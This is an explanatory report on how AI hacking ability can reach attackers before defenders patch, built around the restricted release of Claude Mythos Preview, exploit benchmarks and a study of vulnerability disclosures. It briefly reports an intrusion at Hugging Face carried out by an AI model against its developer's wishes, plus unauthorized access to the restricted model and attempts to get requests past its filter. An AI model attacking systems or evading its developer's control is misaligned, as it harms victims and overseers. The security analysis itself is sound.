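# Offensive windows: when a new AI model's hacking ability arrives before defenders can use it

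## What an offensive window is and what sets its length

An offensive window is a period in which an attacker can use a new capability against systems that are not yet protected from it. Here, the capability is AI models' skill at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep training new general-purpose models, and sometimes a new one is far better at this than the last, a gain called a capability jump. For a while afterward, one party has a tool that can find flaws nobody had noticed, while everyone else has older ones.

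The outcome depends on who that holder is and how quickly others can repair their systems. Defenders have a head start if they can use the new model and attackers cannot. Attackers have an offensive window if they can use it, or something as good, before repairs are finished. One model can produce both in turn. It can also produce both at once, since a large software company may have finished its repairs while a small hospital is months behind.

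### From the flaw to the installed fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as run commands on a stranger's server. It is a zero-day for as long as no fix exists, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. An attack needs both a vulnerability and an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes spotting a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory from working out the precise input that corrupts it in a useful way. The second skill produces the exploit.

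The researcher then tells the maker privately, and the two agree on a date for publishing the details, a process called coordinated disclosure. The maker writes a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, then tests it and ships it. From that day anyone can compare the patched program with the old one, a technique called patch diffing. The differences often lead straight to the flaw, so an attacker who never found the vulnerability can build an exploit that works on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, in *Network Security*, treat this as the software maker's basic dilemma, because an update protects only the customers who install it and disclosure helps attackers against the rest.

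Users can take a long time to install a fix. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traced several flaws through the incident files of the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of break-ins. One was in phf, a directory-lookup program that came with two popular web servers. A researcher published the flaw in February 1996, and advisories explaining how to correct it followed within weeks. Somebody released an automated attack in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply only in August, six months after the correction, and continued until November 1998. The counts are rough because the files include only victims who chose to report, but it is clear enough that most of the damage came after the fix existed.

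### The window as a difference of dates

For one system and one attacker, the length of the window is a subtraction:

*window = date the system gets its protection − date the attacker can exploit it*

If the result is negative or zero, there is no window. Protection usually means an installed patch, though taking the system offline or blocking the attack another way also counts.

Those two dates depend on five earlier ones: the day the developer first has the model, the day defenders get it, the day attackers get an equivalent, the day somebody writes the fix, and the day the system's owner installs it. Attackers may get their equivalent when the developer releases the model to the public, when a rival builds one as good, or when someone publishes an equally strong open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) anybody can download. Users can run an open-weight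 model unmonitored and remove its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, automatic filters and monitoring that limit harmful use. The catch-up time is how long a rival or an open-weight model takes to match a given level of ability.

In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives it to a group of defenders on 1 April. On 10 April they find a flaw in a mail program, and its maker ships a patch 30 days later, on 10 May. A hospital installs the patch after another 60 days, on 9 July. Attackers get an equivalent model on 1 June and need ten days to find the same flaw and write an exploit, so they can attack from 11 June. The hospital's offensive window lasts 28 days, from 11 June to 9 July. The rows below change one thing at a time.

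| Change to the calendar | Attackers can exploit from | Hospital has the patch on | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 June | 9 July | 28 days |
| Defenders get the model on 1 March | 11 June | 8 June | None |
| Attackers get an equivalent on 1 May | 11 May | 9 July | 59 days |
| The maker needs 10 days for the patch | 11 June | 19 June | 8 days |
| The hospital installs within 14 days | 11 June | 24 May | None |
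| A thief copies the model on 15 March | 25 March | 9 July | 106 days |
| Attackers diff the patch with older tools, in 10 days | 20 May | 9 July | 50 days |

The day the model first exists matters because it is the earliest day that anyone could steal the model or that the model could do harm on its own. Moving that day does not by itself change anything for an outside attacker.

The attackers in the last row have no new model. They learned where to look from the defenders' own patch. Even the quick hospital, which installs within 14 days, would then have a four-day window. The two dates in the subtraction are therefore not independent, because releasing a patch speeds up protection and can also make the attack come sooner.

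Early access alone may not be enough, because a head start closes the window only if it is longer than the extra time defenders need. In the original calendar, defenders need 99 days from getting the model to having the patch installed at the hospital: 9 to find the flaw, 30 to write the patch and 60 to install it. Attackers need 10 days, so defenders take 89 days longer. Their head start, from 1 April to 1 June, is 61 days, which leaves the 28-day window.

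That extra time is likely to be large. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to check that a patch doesn't break anything and then wait for users to install it. They build a game-theory model of release timing on that difference. A better AI model mostly shortens the early steps, such as finding flaws. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* gives the example of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, whose work with Anthropic found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. People still had to check each finding, decide how urgent it was, write the fix and distribute it. If discovery speeds up and those steps do not, the number of known but unrepaired flaws grows.

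### Who holds the model first

The developer of a new AI model is usually the first to have its hacking ability. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect the companies that spend most on computing power to encounter each dangerous capability first, because such capabilities tend to need the strongest models. The developer can then use the model to find and report flaws, but it may not notice that the model has this ability. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some abilities become apparent only once a model is widely available. By then, the developer has missed the chance to use its head start.

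Alternatively, the developer can give the model to chosen defenders. Giving defenders more or earlier access to an AI capability than others get is called differential access. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. In a related arrangement called vetted access, the developer checks who a user is and what work they do before giving them a model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that both companies were converging on selective access, and that this gives them a say in which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Only the chosen defenders get the head start, and others benefit only as far as those defenders fix software that the others also use.

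It is worse for defenders if a state or a thief has the model first. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups among those who might break into a developer and copy a model's parameters. Theft gives attackers the model sooner and without warning, and the developer can't monitor how they use the copy. A rich state might not need to steal a model, since it could train its own fairly close to the frontier (the level of the most capable models in existence, released or not).

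Finally, the model itself may attack, against its developer's wishes. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, the attacker was an AI model. Such an attack can come before any outside defender has used the model or even heard of it. Pilz and colleagues note that if advanced models are hard to control, they could also be hard to use for defence, which is the usual remedy.

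### Where the idea comes from

Security writers were using the idea of a window long before AI models could hack. Schneier (2000), in *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure*, described a window that stays open until the maker has patched a vulnerability and the user has installed the patch. He saw two ways to shrink it, which were to limit how many people know about the flaw and have tools to exploit it, or to speed up the repair. He thought limiting knowledge and tools could not work for long, because information spreads and no authority controls it. He also doubted that faster repair would work, since makers ignore problems and administrators leave patches uninstalled. Withholding an AI model is an attempt at the first approach, and giving defenders early access is an attempt at the second. Schneier's window applied to a single vulnerability, while a jump in AI capability can expose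 a great many at once.

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, the economists Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied how long a coordinating body should give a software maker before publishing a flaw. As Landolt and colleagues summarize it, the best deadline in their model lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, giving the maker time to write a patch while still making it hurry. Ninety days, with a possible extension of thirty, became the industry norm. Landolt and colleagues argue that such deadlines protect people only while attackers do not already know the flaw, makers can patch it before someone rediscovers it, and patch diffing takes longer than installing the patch. AI agents make all three conditions harder to meet.

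The timing of model releases became an issue in 2019, when OpenAI built GPT-2, a text generator in four sizes. It feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news and impersonation, so it published the smallest in February and the largest nine months later. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues hoped that this staged release had given others "time to adapt and react". They found little sign of misuse, but reported that students had replicated the model in the meantime and that one group had published its version. Staged release can also fail because of a leak. The parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker first offered hosted access, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

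In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it without giving them the file. He reasoned that a trained model is both information and a tool. Anyone who has the file can copy it, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. If people only have accounts, they can still use the tool under the developer's rules, and the developer can change those rules, withdraw a capability or close an account. This difference matters greatly for hacking ability because it determines whether a developer can reverse a mistaken release.

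Even if a model never leaks, other developers eventually match it. Pilz and colleagues write the performance a developer can reach as *p = f(i)*, where *i* is the money spent on computing for training and *f* improves every year as chips and methods get better. The same performance therefore costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and the same money buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. They want developers and governments to use this time to build defences, with the leader's stronger models where possible. That works less well where attack is inherently easier than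 defence, or where other developers are close behind the leader.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shifted the question from how a capability spreads to how society could reduce the harm from a given level of spread. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner combined the two questions in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She thinks that trying to keep a fixed level of ability out of circulation forever would fail, since the cost of reaching it keeps falling, and would require ever more intrusive controls along the way. Delaying its spread somewhat and forecasting it earlier are both worthwhile because each lengthens the buffer.

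Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the repairs too hard. New techniques might also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. She does not propose the buffer as a solution to AI systems that escape control.

### Two expectations

People who agree on most of this history still disagree about how a capability jump affects security in its first months. Some expect attackers to gain during a transition and defenders to have the advantage later. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that making vulnerabilities easier to find eventually makes software safer, but that advanced attackers may meanwhile use tools that defenders have not yet adopted. This could happen even where both sides have the same access, because it depends partly on adoption.

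Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, gives reasons why an offensive window might last. He writes that AI has on balance helped defenders so far. But the strongest models are increasingly expensive to run, and a defender has to cover the whole network while an attacker can pay to examine one part closely. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools more easily, especially if they do not care what else they break.

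The other camp holds that public access helps defenders from the start. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers can use, which would otherwise stay with a few rich organizations. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, worries that restrictions would hamper the startups and independent researchers who invent things for defenders. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* notes that people raised the same alarm about open models in the GPT-2 era. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs but had no hacking ability.

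Much of this dispute is about when attackers get an equivalent model. Suppose they have none, and the developer in the invented calendar releases its model to everyone on 1 April. The head start disappears, attackers can strike from 11 April, and the hospital's window grows from 28 days to 89. Suppose instead that attackers already have an equivalent on 1 April, and the developer, out of caution, keeps its model from the mail program's defenders until 1 June. The hospital then gets its patch on 8 September, and its window is 150 days. Restricting the model would have kept the window at 28 days in the first case, but it lengthens the window in the second. In the summer of 2026, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, also from DeepLearning.AI, described open-weight models as having almost caught up with the proprietary frontier. If that is right, the second case is closer to becoming real.

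## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision to give defenders access first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, because it believed attackers did not yet have anything as good but soon would. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that a few weeks of searching had turned up thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it.

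Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks unaided. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on the model, states that the decision to hold it back did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's main stated reason for giving defenders access first was the model's skill at building exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried less about the model finding complicated flaws than about it turning flaws into working pieces of an attack and joining them together. Anthropic also wrote, in a May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse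 of such a model.

Some people doubted these reasons. Heise's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* described a heated debate over whether Anthropic was honestly concerned, wanted publicity, or lacked the computing power to offer the model to the public. Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motives, but they could test the model.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's staff had the model for six weeks before the announcement. Before opening an early version to internal use, they spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. They had not done such a review for any previous model.

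| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and its roughly 50 partners | 42 |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations | 98 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, its first public model of this class | 105 |

The public release came 63 days after the April 7 announcement. Many partners had more time than that, because they had already been using the model for several weeks when it was announced. The organizations that joined on June 2 had a week at most, and they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start.

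Sixty-three days is not long for fixing software. Anthropic follows the usual 90-day deadline, so a software maker that learned of a flaw on April 7 could release a patch as late as July 6 and still be on time.

However, attackers did not get the model's hacking ability on June 9. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the launch of Fable 5, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained the restriction: Fable 5 automatically hands risky cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The headline in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it more bluntly. Anthropic offered the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5, only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. For hacking, then,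 the head start could outlast June 9, provided that the filter held and attackers had no equivalent from elsewhere. (Three days later a US government directive suspended access to both models.)

Fable 5 came out only a week after Anthropic wrote, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards a general release would need. Anthropic explained that it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, since defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Sending risky requests to a weaker model gives up much of that precision, because it denies the stronger model's abilities to honest security researchers as well as criminals. This compromise may have let Anthropic release Fable 5 before it had safeguards that were both strong and precise.

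### Simulated networks and Firefox

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, that would take a human about 20 hours. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, came next with an average of 16.

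Mythos Preview could not complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI then tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos version.

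These networks were easy targets because the model started with access, nobody was defending them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. That limit is only partly reassuring, since a hospital that installs patches months late probably has more in common with AISI's networks than a large bank does.

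Mozilla's results with Firefox are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities earlier in the year, and *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 of them were of high severity. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that an early version of Mythos Preview had found 271, about twelve times as many, and that Firefox 150 fixed them all. Mozilla's follow-up, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

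The two searches differed in more than the model. The earlier one lasted two weeks and, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, covered nearly 6,000 C++ files. Mozilla's engineers then built a system that directs a model to a file, has it write and run test cases, and discards suspected bugs it can't reproduce. They tuned this system with Opus 4.6, which already found an impressive number of new flaws, and ran it on many machines at once before switching to Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits both the better models and its own better methods. Its monthly security fixes had already risen from 20 or 30 in 2025 to 60 or 70 in February and March, before jumping to 423 in April. Mozilla's posts don't include a fair comparison, which would run Opus 4.6 through the finished system on the same files.

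Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage from a break-in. Because of this, an attacker usually has to combine even a serious flaw with others. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out which flaws attackers could use.

### Tests of exploit building

Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to exploit the same vulnerabilities, which Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 (the part that runs websites' code). Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded 29 more times, gaining control of the processor's registers.

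Anthropic also regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means taking over what the program does next. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets.

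Those are the developer's own tests. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) offers an outside check, using 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Each model got a description of the flaw and the patch that removed it, so the task resembles what an attacker does after patch diffing. The models had three tries of up to 300 turns each, against an engine with its normal defences on. Software checked for 16 separate achievements, grouped into five levels. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each level at least once.

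| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model could reach the faulty code. The public models could often make it misbehave but then stopped at the sandbox, which Mythos Preview often got past. However, in a side test with OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 reached the last level on one flaw. Runs with Mythos Preview cost about $204 each on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

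Two comparisons make the gap between Mythos Preview and other models look larger than it is. The first is with Opus 4.7. It is newer than Opus 4.6, but ITPro reported that Anthropic had deliberately reduced its hacking ability, so it is a poor proxy for the previous generation. The second is with GPT-5.5. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports scores of 91.1% for Mythos Preview and 58.6% for GPT-5.5 on 21 ExploitBench tasks, but these tasks were chosen because Mythos Preview had solved them.

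*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of software, with 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that into an exploit. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. When given six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well past the second hour.

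Wang and colleagues then reran the successful cases with the defences on. These ordinary defences stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 cases and GPT-5.5 in 21. Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. On the Linux flaws, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview, with 22 successes to 12 before the defences were turned on and 8 to 3 afterward.

Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks, and Anthropic itself ran the Mythos Preview experiments in ExploitGym, with some extra instructions for the model. The exact margin over GPT-5.5 is therefore unreliable, but a rise from 15 to 157 is too large for extra instructions to explain easily.

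### What survives the sceptics

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, but the partners received a stronger version in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the tests, so those tests were too easy to show a difference between them.

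Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into a single index. The April version of Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). If rivals had followed the trend, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026.

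The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that published vulnerabilities of high or critical severity at 21 notable organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, enough for roughly 490,000 ExploitBench runs at the average price. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

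Two smaller tests point the same way. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program with no hint that it is there. In the other test, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But those tools had already checked the code, so the result reflects how few flaws they had left more than how Mythos Preview would compare with them on unchecked code.

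Mozilla's team saw no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, but Mythos Preview offered that level of skill in quantity. Epoch AI judged that it also raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying serious flaws, both of which save time for the people who check the findings.

The jump in exploit building therefore looks real, while the jump in finding flaws may be modest. This affects the case for withholding the model, because attackers could already use public models to look for flaws but lacked an equally easy way to turn them into attacks. Defenders could also have started searching without Mythos Preview. Anthropic noted in May that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, and that the program had spurred other organizations to use those models.

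### Who got the model and what came with it

Anthropic launched the program with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, whose fixes would also protect people outside the program.

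Anthropic was clearer about how it chose the June group. Each organization had to have code that could lead to catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare.

Partners shared the $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic's terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Money matters because volunteers maintain much of the software in question. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026),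 head of the Linux Foundation, argued that these volunteers would adopt the tools widely only if access was free. He expected the transition to be the most dangerous period, when attackers might gain a significant advantage.

In May Anthropic began sharing its search tools with qualifying security teams outside the program as well. The tools included ready-made instructions, a system for scanning code and sorting the findings, and a tool that maps the likely targets in a piece of software. A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted professionals use Anthropic's public models without some of the usual safeguards. In October Anthropic moved Project Glasswing's members into an expanded version of the Cyber Verification Program.

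### How the head start could have ended early

On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the first day it was available. Arab News carried the story the next day in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was located from details of the company's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

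The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out in its headline that the group got access before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

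By a strict definition, Anthropic's partners never had a complete head start, because other people also had access to the model. Everyone else was protected because those people did not want to attack anything. They also had no copy of the model's parameters and could use it only through systems that Anthropic or its vendor controlled and could close.

Until Fable 5's public release on June 9, an attacker who wanted the underlying model's hacking ability had to get into a restricted system. After the release, anyone could use the model, and an attacker could instead try to get a request past the filter.

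Rivals could also end the head start without breaking any rules. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. By then, GPT-5.5 had already matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network.

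## What Project Glasswing's head start achieved

A head start helps when defenders remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Nobody can count those flaws directly, so researchers have counted the flaws that software makers published, attackers exploited and open-source maintainers patched. By November 2026 these counts left little doubt that Anthropic's partners were finding far more flaws than before, but it was much less clear whether anyone suffered fewer attacks as a result.

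### Published flaws at the partner companies

The fullest evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), by an economist at Queen Mary University of London. Mosk examined all 176,384 vulnerabilities added to the CVE list, the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities, between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database. For each one, he identified whose product it was in, who had found it (where the records named anyone) and whether attackers were known to have exploited it.

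He compared 13 organizations that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese companies, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. The 13 were Anthropic, its eleven launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have joined the program. It bars Russian companies too, but few of those publish CVEs. Including the nine that did added only ten vulnerabilities and didn't change the result.

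The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same months, here October 2025 to September 2026. In words, the equation is

*log(1 + N) = company effect + month effect + β × access + error*

where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities a company published in a month. The company effect absorbs each company's usual level, and the month effect absorbs whatever happened to everybody that month. What remains, *β*, is the extra change at companies that had the model. The logarithm turns this into a proportional change. That matters because the 13 published 29 vulnerabilities each in an average month before the launch, while the average Chinese company published fewer than one.

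Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since *e* to the power 0.784 is about 2.2, companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese ones. He estimates the increase at about 36 extra vulnerabilities per company per month. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities, which have an above-median score for the damage they allow, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose by about as much as those of memory errors, which AI finds easily because they make a program crash.

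The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the vulnerability fell from 75 days to 22, while the number of vulnerabilities that had waited more than three months did not change, so the companies were not just publishing a backlog of old reports.

The comparison works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the program. They had not clearly diverged in the months before it, and when Mosk repeated the test with a launch date one year earlier, he found no effect. He also checked whether China had started to hold vulnerabilities back, which would have exaggerated the result, but Chinese companies' vulnerabilities rose from about 157 a month to 193.

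So the increase is hard to doubt, but its cause is less certain, because Chinese companies could not use Mythos Preview or any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's other models. The partners had Claude Opus 4.6 from February and GPT-5.5 from late April. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February onward, the increase linked to Mythos Preview shrinks from about 120% to about 63%. That split is rough, because the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and some of its effect is probably counted as Opus 4.6's.

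A second comparison avoids this problem by using 26 large non-Chinese companies, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which could use the same public models as the partners. In this comparison the increase was only about 40%, and the estimate is much less certain because it stops in May, before Anthropic enlarged the program.

The difference probably also understates what the model does, because some companies in the comparison group seem to have had it too. Cloudflare is one of the 26, but Anthropic wrote in its May update that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, in a passage about what partners had done with Mythos Preview. Oracle may be another such company. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had named Oracle, his employer, as a partner in the same update.

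### Who found the extra flaws

The records often credit whoever found a vulnerability. The table gives Mosk's averages for the 13 organizations.

| Credited finder | Vulnerabilities per company per month, before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | 4 | 32 |
| Outside people and organizations | 18 | 54 |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 |
| All | 29 | 116 |

These raw averages quadrupled, which is more than the estimated doubling. The estimate is smaller because it subtracts the Chinese trend and gives every company equal weight. The raw averages depend heavily on Microsoft and Google, which published about two thirds of the 13 companies' total after the launch.

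The eightfold rise in finds by the companies' own staff is the best sign that Mythos Preview caused the increase, since they had access to it. But outsiders accounted for more of the total increase, and they had no access to the model unless they worked for other partners. Most of the new outside reports came from people with no credited finds in the 2024 records. They may have been using the public models, which were also improving. If so, some of the rise would have happened without Project Glasswing.

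Mosk looked more closely at the 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. Many of them earn bug bounties, which companies pay for valid reports. A researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. These researchers were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

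This is consistent with the tripling of outside reports, because newcomers outnumbered the experienced researchers. The fall was also tiny, at about one flaw every two years even for the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the partners' code, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. If the move is real, though, companies without Mythos Preview got some benefit from the program, because experienced researchers started looking at their code instead.

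### Whether fixing kept up

Mosk tested whether the additional discoveries slowed repairs, using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, passes them to the software's maker, and records the dates of the report and the fix. Relative to other companies, those with access fixed these flaws as fast as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for their users, also kept pace, typically shipping fixes for the partners' vulnerabilities within a day of publication.

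However, these measurements include only flaws that have been fixed and published, so they would miss a growing backlog of unfixed ones. There is reason to suspect such a backlog. Anthropic reported in May that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 organizations he studied. The two groups differ, but that explains little of the gap. Mosk concludes that limited capacity to fix flaws may be delaying the disclosure of others.

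### More flaws, the same number of attacks

Mosk found that, before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the share for Chinese companies.

The share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall without any change in the number of attacks, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean better security. Suppose a company publishes 100 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 10 of them. If the company then gets a better search tool and publishes 250, and attackers exploit the same 10, the share drops from 10% to 4% even though the tool hasn't prevented any attacks.

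Something close to this happened. Before the launch, the 13 organizations published about 340 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those (1.9%) within three months. After the launch, disclosures rose by at least two thirds but the number exploited stayed at about 6.5, so the share fell. Mosk himself attributes the drop to "dilution".

The same goes for the share of vulnerabilities that attackers were already using when the maker published them, which fell by about 70% relative to Chinese companies. Makers often learn of these flaws by catching an attack, but they find the others by searching their own code. Adding hundreds of flaws from code searches therefore lowers the share almost automatically. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers had found first stayed at about four a month.

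These counts are too small for firm conclusions. Mosk's standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38% in exploitation within three months, compared with the large non-Chinese companies, so the program might have prevented half of the attacks or none.

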